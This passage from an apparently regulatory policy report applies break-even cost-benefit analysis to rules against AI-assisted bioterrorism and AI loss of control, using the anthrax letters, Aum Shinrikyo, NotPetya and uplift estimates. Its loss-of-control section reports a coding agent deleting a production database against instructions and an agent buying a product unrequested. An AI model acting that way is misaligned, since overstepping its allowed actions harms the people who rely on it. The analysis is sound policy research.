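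But the $60 billion bought vaccines and laboratories that have some value, including against natural epidemics, so at most the wasted part is a loss. The letters also arrived within weeks of September 11, which would have led Congress to spend more on counterterrorism anyway. Much of the money went on equipment and research that the country would not have to buy again after a second attack. Counting the full sum would also be circular, because every precaution against the next attack would raise the apparent cost of the last one and so seem to justify more precautions. An agency should therefore leave biodefence spending out of the loss. If it can show that another attack would lead to more wasteful spending, it can add that waste as a separate item.

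### Aum Shinrikyo, 1994–95

Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, in central Japan, in June 1994, and on five Tokyo subway trains on March 20, 1995. The Matsumoto attack killed seven people, and an eighth victim, who never recovered, died in 2008. The Tokyo attack eventually killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. At the American value of a statistical life, the 22 deaths come to $220 million.

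The number of injuries depends on the definition. About 5,500 people sought medical help in Tokyo, but doctors judged only about a thousand of them to be moderately ill or worse. At $50,000 per injury, the first count would give $275 million and the second $50 million. As with the anthrax letters, many people who went to hospital were worried but well.

Clean-up after Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the subway was a minor expense because sarin evaporates, and the subway was running again within about a day. Most of the harm was to people. Anthrax spores can survive in a building for years, so most of the measurable cost of the letters was for buildings.

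There is no widely accepted figure for the total economic loss. The closest record is the relief Japan paid to victims of Aum's crimes under a 2008 law. Payments ranged from ¥100,000 for a minor injury to ¥30 million for people who needed constant care, and totalled about ¥3 billion, or roughly $30 million. They are a poor measure of the victims' losses because the law also covered Aum's other crimes and legislators chose the amounts as relief.

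Aum also tried to make biological weapons, starting in 1990. Its members sprayed biological material several times, hoping to kill large numbers of people, but as far as anyone knows they killed nobody. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the programme. The team interviewed key members, including some on death row, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The programme failed even though Aum had trained scientists, thousands of followers, assets that most estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and years in which the police largely left it alone. Danzig, a former Navy secretary, said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe but that biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

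A failed attack adds almost nothing to total losses, but it is evidence about how likely a successful one is. The yearly probability of a successful attack is roughly the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Aum's programme shows that a rich and determined group will try to cause mass death with germs, which raises the estimate of attempts. It also shows that such a group can fail, which lowers the estimate of success. A list of only successful attacks leaves out both facts. Estimating the two numbers separately is particularly useful for AI, because uplift mainly raises the chance of success.

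Aum's attempts should count as closer to one failure than to ten, because the same people made the same errors each time. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that such groups succeed 10 percent of the time or 50 percent of the time, an average of 30 percent. A failure is more likely if the true rate is 10 percent, so one failure should raise the probability of that rate to about 64 percent and lower the average to 24 percent. If Aum had sprayed ten times, treating these as ten separate failures would lower the average too far, to about 10 percent.

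The list of failures is also incomplete. Investigators learned the details of Aum's biological work largely because the subway attack led to mass arrests, and other groups may have failed without anyone noticing. If so, there have been more attempts than the record contains, and a smaller share of them succeeded.

With so few cases, authors who expect more attacks with such weapons and authors who discount the threat both cite Aum, according to the bibliography *CBRN Annotated Bib*. After the 1990s, several public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) found that none of those forecasts had come true roughly 25 years after Aum was active.

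### NotPetya, 2017

On June 27, 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through tax software that most companies operating in Ukraine used. It spread from the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinationals into their global networks and reached more than 60 countries. Victims saw a ransom demand, but the attackers had no way to restore the files. Nobody has clearly traced a death to the attack, although it disabled computers in an American hospital system.

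When the White House blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, it cited only "billions of dollars in damage", Insurance Journal (2018) reported. The $10 billion figure became public that August in a *Wired* article by Andy Greenberg, who attributed it to a White House assessment and said that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, had confirmed it. The White House has not published the assessment, so outsiders can't check which losses it counted or how.

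Later compilations make the figure look better supported than it is. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer 2026) gathers 93 published estimates for 24 large cyberattacks and other computer failures since 1998, including five for NotPetya. Johansmeyer discarded two of the five as outliers and found the other three in a tight range, from $8 billion to $10 billion. But the $8 billion estimate was Johansmeyer's own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. The three average $9.3 billion, so the remaining estimate must also be about $10 billion, and it may be the White House figure again.

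The two discarded estimates, $3 billion and $57 billion, come from *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021), which models how losses spread among firms that depend on one another. Johansmeyer objected to the paper's method and to the width of the range. The range is too wide to be of much use to a regulator, but the model behind it is published.

Company accounts give firmer but smaller numbers. In *Pirates without Borders* (2020), Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, economists at the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board, searched securities filings and about 4,500 news articles for listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly. They found eight with usable data, and the losses they collected total $1.8 billion.

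| Company | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Merck (pharmaceuticals) | $670m |
| FedEx (delivery) | $400m |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300m |
| Mondelez (food) | $180m |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117m |
| Nuance (medical transcription) | $92m |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43m |
| WPP (advertising) | $15m |

Even these entries are uncertain. Estimates for Merck, a well-documented victim, vary more than sixfold, partly because they measure different things. In its own results, Merck attributed about $260 million of lost sales in 2017 to the attack. The $670 million also includes manufacturing and repair costs. A list in *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* gives $870 million, and a tally based on insurance data gives about $1.7 billion.

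Lost sales can also overstate the damage. A company that sells less usually spends less on production, and some sales are only delayed. Beiersdorf said €35 million of sales had moved from one quarter to the next. Merck borrowed vaccine from a government stockpile, partly because the attack had stopped production, and this reduced its third-quarter sales by about $240 million. It later replaced some of the vaccine, so the reduction for the whole year was $125 million.

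American prosecutors' estimate of the losses was close to the companies' own figures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) put the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. MeriTalk identifies them as a Pennsylvania hospital system, FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express and a large drug company, evidently Merck. Merck's and FedEx's filings report combined losses of $1.07 billion.

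The insurance-based tally comes from Johansmeyer's 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. It adds the $1.7 billion for Merck, $1 billion for FedEx, $300 million for Maersk, $1.3 billion for other companies and $560 million for Ukraine, for a total of about $4.9 billion. Johansmeyer assumed that companies that published no figure lost little, since large listed firms would have had to disclose a serious loss. If that is right, about half of the $10 billion has no identifiable victim, unless many small and private firms bore it.

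The Ukrainian component of the total, $560 million, is itself a guess. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traced it to a remark by Ukraine's finance minister, who offered 0.5 percent of GDP as his "boldest assumption". Researchers then repeated this upper limit as an estimate. Johansmeyer thought the true loss might be as low as $200 million.

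### Losses passed on to customers

When a company cannot ship or produce, it also harms the firms that rely on it, and their losses do not appear in the company's accounts. Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure these losses. They identified 233 customers of the eight companies and compared the change in each customer's profits with the change at unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. For example, they might compare a maker of medical equipment that ships with Maersk with a similar maker that uses another shipping line. The data cover 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018.

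After the attack, the customers' yearly profits as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison firms, about a quarter of a typical firm's profit rate. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points. Profits dropped by 2.9 points at customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry, but did not fall measurably at those with five or more. The economists found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on the customers' own customers. This pattern is consistent with missed deliveries, but the economist Michael Gofman pointed out other possible explanations in a conference discussion of the study (Gofman 2020), such as a supplier hit by the attack offering its customers less credit.

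The dollar total is much less certain. Roland (2020) reports in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* that the first version of the study put customers' losses at $15 billion. The estimate was $10 billion in an October 2020 draft and $7.3 billion in the July 2021 revision. The last figure is four times the direct losses, and the economists call it conservative.

According to a footnote, the $7.3 billion estimate combines the 1.3-point effect with the number of customers and their average assets and profit rates in four size groups. Those averages imply total profits of about $558 billion a year, and 1.3 percent of that is $7.3 billion. But the measured effect was 1.3 percentage points of assets, not 1.3 percent of profits. The customers' assets come to about $9.1 trillion, so the measured effect, taken literally, would mean a loss of some $118 billion a year, which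 is not believable for stoppages that lasted a few weeks. An average across firms is a poor basis for a total in dollars because the comparison gives small and large customers equal weight, while the largest quarter of the customers held about four-fifths of the assets.

The $7.3 billion figure therefore seems to rest on an error or an unexplained shortcut. The study provides good evidence that the attack hurt customers with few alternatives, but weak evidence of their total losses. Even a correct total would need adjustment before use in a cost-benefit analysis, because some of the profit these customers lost presumably went to their competitors.

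The White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". In Johansmeyer's dataset, it cost $13 billion in 2025 prices, less than the average of about $16 billion and far less than the $73 billion for MyDoom, a 2004 computer worm. Many of the older estimates come from a single consultancy that published no method, so this ranking is not much more reliable than the White House's.

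The table below sorts the main figures by how people obtained them. It leaves out biodefence spending and puts no price on the deaths.

| Episode | Deaths | Measured loss | Modelled loss | Official guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters | 5 | $320m for testing and cleaning buildings | $177m in medical spending | Up to $5bn for the Postal Service; over $1bn in all, according to the FBI |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks | 22 | About ¥3bn ($30m) in relief payments, including for other crimes | None in wide use | None in wide use |
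| NotPetya | None clearly traced | $1.8bn at eight companies | $7.3bn for their customers (doubtful arithmetic); $3bn to $57bn in all | $10bn worldwide; up to $560m in Ukraine |

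## From the cost of a past attack to the benefit of a misuse rule

Past attacks can supply a rough figure for the loss, one of the three inputs in the net-benefit formula. An agency that lacks the other two can use break-even analysis, the fallback in Circular A-4, and ask whether anyone could reasonably expect the rule to prevent enough harm to cover its cost.

The calculation sets the net benefit, (*p* − *p′*)*L* − *C*, to zero. Rearranging gives:

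**required reduction in yearly probability = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss per attack**

Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and is meant to prevent an attack that would cost $10 billion. To break even, the rule must lower the yearly probability of an attack by one percentage point ($100 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.01), say from 3 percent to 2 percent. That would prevent an average of one attack every hundred years. The required reduction is the same whether the probability starts at 3 percent or 30 percent, but the rule cannot break even if it starts below 1 percent, because the probability cannot fall below zero.

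The answer also depends heavily on the size of the loss. In the table, the rule always costs $100 million a year, and only the attack changes.

| Attack | Loss | Required cut in yearly probability | One attack prevented every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters (clean-up, medical care and deaths) | $0.55bn | 18 points | 5.5 years |
| NotPetya, losses reported by eight companies | $1.8bn | 5.6 points | 18 years |
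| NotPetya, White House figure | $10bn | 1 point | 100 years |
| Epidemic with 100,000 deaths, at $10m each | $1,000bn | 0.01 points | 10,000 years |

A misuse rule is therefore more than five times easier to justify if the agency accepts the unpublished White House estimate of NotPetya's cost than if it relies on company accounts.

### Break-even in security rules

The Department of Homeland Security (2011) published a full break-even calculation for its proposed rule on ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into a bomb. Buyers and sellers would have to register, the department would check them against the government's terrorist watch list, and sellers would refuse unregistered buyers. To estimate the cost of an attack, the department used the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. It valued each death at $6 million and added direct costs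 such as replacing the building, for a total of $1.35 billion. The rule would cost about $95.5 million a year, so it would break even if it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years.

The 14-year break-even point is only approximate. It would be 31 years at the department's lowest estimate of the yearly cost, $43 million, and 9 years at its highest, $148 million. Valuing each death at $10 million, as regulators do now, would raise it from 14 years to about 21.

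It is also hard to say whether the rule could have met the test. Even if the count starts with the bombing itself, the United States had seen one attack of that kind in 16 years. At that rate a perfect rule would have fallen slightly short of one prevented attack every 14.1 years, so the case for it depended on attacks becoming more frequent, or on the rule stopping smaller ones too. The department's analysis does not draw on the anthrax letters, Aum Shinrikyo or NotPetya. According to CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*, the rule was still only a proposal in June 2019. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the same department.)

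NotPetya does appear in the Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025), a rule that requires the owners of American-flagged vessels and port facilities to adopt a cybersecurity plan, appoint a cybersecurity officer, run drills and test their defences. The Coast Guard put the cost at $138.7 million a year and declined to put a value on the benefit. It said it could not forecast how many attacks would occur without the rule, how much damage they would do, how many the rule would stop, or what precautions firms would take anyway. Its discussion of benefits has no break-even figure either. There the Coast Guard describes the 2017 attack on "a major global shipping company", evidently Maersk, gives the company's loss as nearly $300 million, and says that measures such as prompt software updates would likely prevent a repeat.

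At $300 million per attack, the rule must prevent one attack about every 2.2 years to break even. At $10 billion, the estimated damage from the whole of NotPetya, it would have to prevent one every 72 years, but most of that damage fell on drug makers, food companies and others that a rule for ships and ports does not cover. The break-even rate for this rule lies somewhere between the two, since a paralysed port also costs its customers money.

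The Coast Guard cited a study that counted 46 successful cyberattacks with a significant impact on the maritime industry worldwide between 2010 and 2020, or 4.2 a year. But the study did not define "significant", so the size of these attacks is unknown, and an analyst cannot multiply their frequency by the loss from one very large attack.

A break-even figure would have helped the Coast Guard choose between versions of the rule. It considered making firms hire testers to break into their systems every year instead of every five years, but decided that the extra cost, about $43.5 million a year, was too high. It also said that the rule's other measures, such as vulnerability scans and yearly audits, might make yearly testing less necessary. If an attack costs $300 million, yearly testing would have to prevent one more Maersk-sized loss about every seven years to break even. That is a lot to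 expect if the other measures already stop most attacks.

The proposed federal rule on reporting cyber incidents would cost much more. It would require companies in critical industries to report significant incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024) gives an official cost estimate of more than $2.6 billion up to 2033, or about $260 million a year. To break even, the rule would have to prevent one $10 billion attack every 38 years, or one attack every seven years with losses of $1.8 billion, the documented figure for NotPetya.

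Some analysts start from a model of all attacks instead of a single example. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* did this for a rule on the documents that travellers must show at American land borders, because the usual data on the benefits of security rules were inadequate. It took the expected annual loss from terrorism from a commercial model built for insurers, then calculated the percentage by which the rule would have to reduce that loss to break even. If the expected loss were $2 billion a year, a rule costing $100 million a year would have to cut it by 5 percent. This method avoids having to choose one dramatic attack, but the expected loss depends on the probability of attacks, which break-even analysis was supposed to make unnecessary to estimate.

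None of these calculations provides evidence that a rule works. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) noted that break-even analysis, like the other methods the White House budget office recommends, does not by itself address the link between a rule and its expected benefits. Reviewers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, found this gap when they graded an aviation security rule. They gave the transport security agency four points out of five for its treatment of uncertainty, which included break-even results for four attack scenarios. They gave it no points for evidence that its approach would work, because it had shown no sign that earlier aircraft rules had succeeded.

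### What AI adds to the formula

A rule on AI models can take away only the help that the models give. If a developer makes its model refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, a would-be attacker still has textbooks, colleagues and search engines. The benefit of the rule therefore depends on uplift, and on how much of the uplift the rule removes:

**yearly benefit = (yearly probability with AI help − yearly probability without it) × share of the difference that the rule removes × loss per attack**

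If the $10 billion attack has a yearly probability of 1 percent without AI and 1.4 percent with it, a rule that removes half of that uplift lowers the probability by 0.2 percentage points and is worth $20 million a year. An analyst who wrongly credited the rule with halving the whole 1.4 percent would value it at $70 million a year. The rule's benefit is also limited to reducing the uplift that remains after developers' voluntary safeguards.

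Researchers usually measure uplift in trials that compare people who have a model's help with people who have only the internet. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that such studies are common for biological and chemical weapons because nobody has reliable estimates of the risk itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a July compilation, calls biological uplift "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". It lists a 2024 model that scored about 30 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting and gave no significant uplift, and a 2026 model that scored about 52 percent and gave uplift described as "modest". It rates trials with experts as the most relevant evidence of risk, but developers do not run them in a standard way, so uplift that two companies both call "modest" may differ in size.

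A trial can show that more people complete a laboratory task. To use that finding in the formula, an analyst must also estimate how many of those people would attack anyone, and with what result.

### From laboratory skill to deaths per year

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, made this conversion for a single scenario, in which one to five people engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model's six inputs are the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share whom the authorities or suppliers would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

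Righetti then supposed that AI systems passed two tests. In the first, a controlled trial, they would enable an extra 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise influenza. In the second, they would help produce attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. The table gives the main estimates, assuming that nobody adds further safeguards.

| | Without this AI help | With it |
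|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs (150,000) who could make a virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates (20 million) who could | 1% | 11% |
| Others (200 million) who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
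| Deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The pool of capable people grows elevenfold, but the yearly probability grows only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumed the newcomers are less likely to try. Each year, about 0.3 in a million of the biologists would attempt an attack, compared with 0.03 in a million of the graduates, or 0.06 with AI help. The extra 12,000 deaths a year are equivalent to roughly $100 billion in damage, the level that OpenAI's safety framework uses to define severe harm. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, the estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year.

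These inputs come from case studies of bioterrorism, comparisons with other kinds of rare event, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. Laboratory trials can check some of them, but not how many graduates in a million would try to start an epidemic. Because the inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in that number changes the result tenfold. Righetti's 90 percent range is therefore wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year with AI help. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower central estimates, in which the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and deaths rise from 2,000 to 8,000.

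An agency should not put the 12,000 straight into a cost-benefit analysis, because Righetti's central figures are medians and expected loss is an average. When a few simulated results are enormous, the average is much higher than the median. If the uncertainty about deaths with AI help follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, the average is nearly 60,000 deaths a year, about four times the median. The extra deaths come from the top few percent of the simulations, which nobody can check against experience.

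A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, provides a second estimate of the risk and an estimate of the share of uplift that safeguards could remove. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

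The fivefold increase is not independent of Righetti's sevenfold one, so it supports that figure less than it appears to. Righetti used data from a forecasting survey and thanked the institute for helping to run the survey of reviewers. Both figures also depend on experts' opinions about an event that none of the experts has seen.

The same experts estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the yearly risk would be 1.25 percent without safeguards and 0.4 percent with them. The safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added to the original 0.3 percent, or about 89 percent of the increase. At $10 million per death, and counting only the minimum of 100,000 deaths, that reduction is worth $8.5 billion a year.

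Only part of that benefit can be credited to an AI rule, because the question covered a package of safeguards. Developers would protect their models against users who try to get around refusals, and would prevent anyone outside the company from downloading the most capable models. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders. Screening would hinder even attackers who never use AI, and that part of the benefit would come from a different rule. The package's cost would also include whatever people lose when they can no longer download and adapt the best models.

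### A growing pool of attackers

The number of attacks in past decades reflects what weapons cost then. Righetti cites an estimate that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, which few groups with similar aims could have afforded. If the price falls, future attempts could come from a larger pool of groups than past attempts did.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report published in August, models this process for AI capabilities. Each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. After a leading developer demonstrates a capability, it becomes cheaper to reproduce as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, and the gap widens between the number who want it and the number the authorities are willing to allow. Controls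 can therefore weaken even when the policy stays the same.

This affects two parts of the benefit formula. Without the rule, the probability of an attack rises over time, so a frequency from the 1990s underestimates it. The share of uplift that the rule removes falls over time, as more attackers find a model that the rule doesn't cover. Sytsma concludes that measures such as export controls give governments a limited time, which they should use to protect the scarce inputs that turn a capability into harm. Synthetic DNA is an obvious candidate.

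Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year for ten years but stops working after three. Without discounting, the benefits from those three years must cover all ten years of costs. To break even against a $10 billion attack, the rule must therefore cut the annual probability of the attack by 3.3 percentage points while it works, rather than the 1 point needed if it worked for all ten years. An assessment that assumes a constant effect over the usual ten-year period would understate the required reduction.

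The RAND model is deliberately simple and indicates the direction of change more than a rate. It does not establish how many of the actors newly able to afford a weapon would want to kill people with it. Righetti estimates that very few would, so the yearly probability stays near 1 percent even with almost a million capable people.

### Small attacks and large ones

The anthrax letters killed five people, while the epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million. By Righetti's definitions, the letters do not count as the feared event, because anthrax does not spread from person to person and the deaths were far below 10,000. Aum Shinrikyo's attacks do not count either, because more than five people worked on its weapons. Nobody acting alone has ever caused an epidemic, so the misuse that most concerns people who write AI rules about biology is, like loss of control, unprecedented.

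Scaling up the smaller attack does not solve this. The damage from anthrax depends on how much of it the attacker makes and how many buildings it gets into. A contagious virus makes more of itself, so the damage depends on how easily it spreads and how quickly people respond. Natural epidemics are a better guide to that loss than any attack, but they can't be used to estimate how often someone will start one on purpose. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, propose a score for AI models that is meant to resemble expected casualties per incident. They list each agent's average casualties in major events since 1975, but no such average exists for a virus that no one has used as a weapon.

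An agency can still use the past attacks to estimate the benefit of a rule meant to prevent another attack of the same size, but that rule has to meet the much harder test in the first row of the table at the start of this section.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. It points out that American insurers already have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Such scenarios can help estimate how large a loss would be, but they do not make up for the shortage of past cases from which to estimate how often it would occur.

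Frequency estimates from a handful of cases are very imprecise. If an analyst counts two attacks of some kind in fifty years, the obvious estimate is 4 percent a year, but the 95 percent range runs from about 0.5 percent to 14 percent. For an event with no cases in fifty years, the range runs from zero to about 6 percent a year. Both ranges assume that attacks occur independently at a steady rate, and the rate has probably not been steady.

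Attackers, unlike car crashes, also adapt to rules. A bomber who cannot buy ammonium nitrate may use another chemical, and someone whose questions one model refuses may try a different model. If half of the attackers whom a rule blocks succeed by another route, the rule must block twice as many to break even. An agency that presents its break-even figure as "one attack prevented" therefore assumes that the blocked attacker gives up. A rule can still help when attackers switch methods, since the second-best method may be slower, less deadly or more likely to attract the police.

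### What a threshold can settle

Supporters of break-even analysis can reply that most of these objections don't apply to it. The threshold is a cost divided by a loss and doesn't depend on how often attacks occur, so the short record and the change in attackers don't affect it.

The reply is correct about the arithmetic. But to decide on the rule, someone must compare the threshold with a belief about how many attacks the rule would prevent, and that belief, even if unstated, involves a frequency. The frequency of attacks limits how many any rule can prevent, and the limit is lower for a rule on AI, which can remove at most the uplift. Stating the threshold helps readers see that they disagree about frequency. If an agency announces that its rule must prevent one attack every fourteen years to break even, readers who think such attacks happen once in fifty years will reject it, and readers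 who expect one every five years may accept it.

Break-even analysis can settle whether a rule is worth its cost when all serious estimates of the rule's effect fall on the same side of the threshold. The Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule for AI developers would have cost about $500,000 a year, so it would have broken even by preventing one $10 billion attack every 20,000 years. Almost anyone who thinks such reports would ever lead officials to stop an attack should accept that the rule would have done at least that well. The remaining question is whether the reports would ever have that effect.

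Righetti's reviewers provide a stricter test for a more expensive rule against an engineered epidemic. At the low end of their ranges, AI raises deaths from 100 a year to 550. Subtracting one low end from the other is rough, but it suggests that AI adds 450 deaths a year, valued at $4.5 billion. A rule costing $100 million a year would break even by preventing about 2 percent of those deaths. On these numbers, even a fairly sceptical reader should favour the rule if it works slightly.

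That result depends on whose deaths the agency counts. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, American agencies should focus on effects on people in the United States. If one death in 25 were American, roughly the country's share of the world's population, the low estimate of the uplift would fall to 18 deaths a year, worth $180 million, and the rule would have to remove more than half of the uplift. With the reviewers' central estimate of 6,000 extra deaths a year, 240 of them American, removing 4 percent would be enough.

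The cost of the rule matters just as much. Suppose that keeping the most capable models closed cost the economy $10 billion a year. With deaths worldwide counted, the rule would have to remove about 17 percent of the uplift in the reviewers' central estimate to break even. At the low end of their estimates, its cost would exceed its benefit even if it removed all the uplift.

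## Why loss of control has no loss record, and which partial precedents exist

Break-even analysis divides a rule's cost by the loss it is meant to prevent. For misuse, analysts can take that loss from a past attack. To find a past case of loss of control, they first have to decide what would count as one, and the main official definitions disagree.

### What counts as losing control

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act defines it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the two definitions for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

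Two real incidents show how much the definitions differ. A coding agent wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when a user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both incidents fit the European wording, because neither user could reliably direct the system, but they don't fit the safety report's wording, because people easily took back control.

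Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters meant to include such cases. The code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and one unwanted purchase has none. A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is harder to read so narrowly. Its definition includes systems that deviate from their designers' or operators' rules, so a chatbot that gives a single forbidden answer would seem to qualify. Loss of control is already a legal term in the EU code and in California's SB 53, so its definition affects developers' duties as well as which incidents analysts count. Other industries have not settled on one meaning either. In the nuclear industry, the term can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

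Stix and colleagues read 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They then proposed three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | Harm | Containment | Boundary | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
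| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Easy | Below $1.4bn | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult and perhaps costly, but possible | From $1.4bn up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, such as human extinction | Impossible | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

The $1.4 billion comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the greatest threats to the country. The department and its partners set the minimum loss for a "national-level event" at $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and at $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation. So if an AI system opened the wrong dam gates and caused a $500 million flood, the event would exceed the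 department's threshold for floods but would still be only a Deviation.

Stix and colleagues describe their boundaries as inexact and economic damage as an imperfect measure. They wanted to rank scenarios by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but they used the same dollar estimate for both, so the ranking reflects only economic damage. A failure that causes $2 billion of damage in an hour and then stops ranks the same as one that causes $2 billion of damage over a year while people try to end it.

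They also left out scenarios in which people lose power to AI systems without any disaster, because the outcome is so uncertain. Such a loss of control could coincide with rapid economic growth, and it might then count as a gain in a cost-benefit analysis. Stix and colleagues add that the moment people lose control may be hard to identify, since the damage may come much later.

None of the 12 scenarios falls below the threshold, and Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" should not cover smaller events. A simpler explanation may be that people rarely write detailed scenarios about minor mishaps.

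### From a definition to a frequency and a loss

Whether loss of control has many recorded cases or none depends on how it is defined. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that the number of incidents in which AI caused harm has surged in recent years. An analyst who counts every Deviation could estimate a yearly frequency from such records after removing cases of misuse. But a rising count may only reflect wider use. If the number of companies running AI agents and the number reporting accidents both double, each agent is as dangerous as before.

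An analyst who counts only Bounded and Strict events has no events to work with. Stix and colleagues knew of no real event on that scale in 2025, and Jackson (2026) still called the costs of observed AI incidents relatively modest in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper from July. If AI systems have been capable of causing such an event for three years, the absence of one is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a yearly probability from zero to about 63 percent. (For an attack that has not happened in fifty years, the upper limit was about 6 percent.) Even this wide range assumes that the yearly probability is constant, although the systems change from month to month.

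The loss is no easier to estimate. Estimated losses in the 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, a factor of about 18,000. The scenarios at the lower end include engineered pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues matched half of the 12 to published estimates for the same or similar events, and made their own rough calculations for the rest.

The top figure, roughly five years of the world's output, stands for human extinction. Researchers disagree about whether a loss of control could go that far. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Michael Vermeer and other RAND researchers concluded that AI could cause human extinction, but only with extreme difficulty. They considered a pandemic a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. If they are right, the largest loss is very improbable, but it still counts in the calculation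 because it is so large. Putting a real upper limit on the loss would require showing that extinction is impossible, which the RAND researchers did not do.

Insurers might be able to price some harms that have only partial precedents. In the AI Frontiers essay *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the US government ask insurers to estimate total losses from hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorist attacks. Carpenter acknowledges that some writers doubt insurers can ever price AI risk, because cyber insurance is still undeveloped after two decades.

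### Evidence that a rule would help

Even if an agency could estimate how often loss of control would occur and how much harm it would cause, it would still need evidence that its rule reduces either the frequency or the harm. So far, it would find mainly opinions and models.

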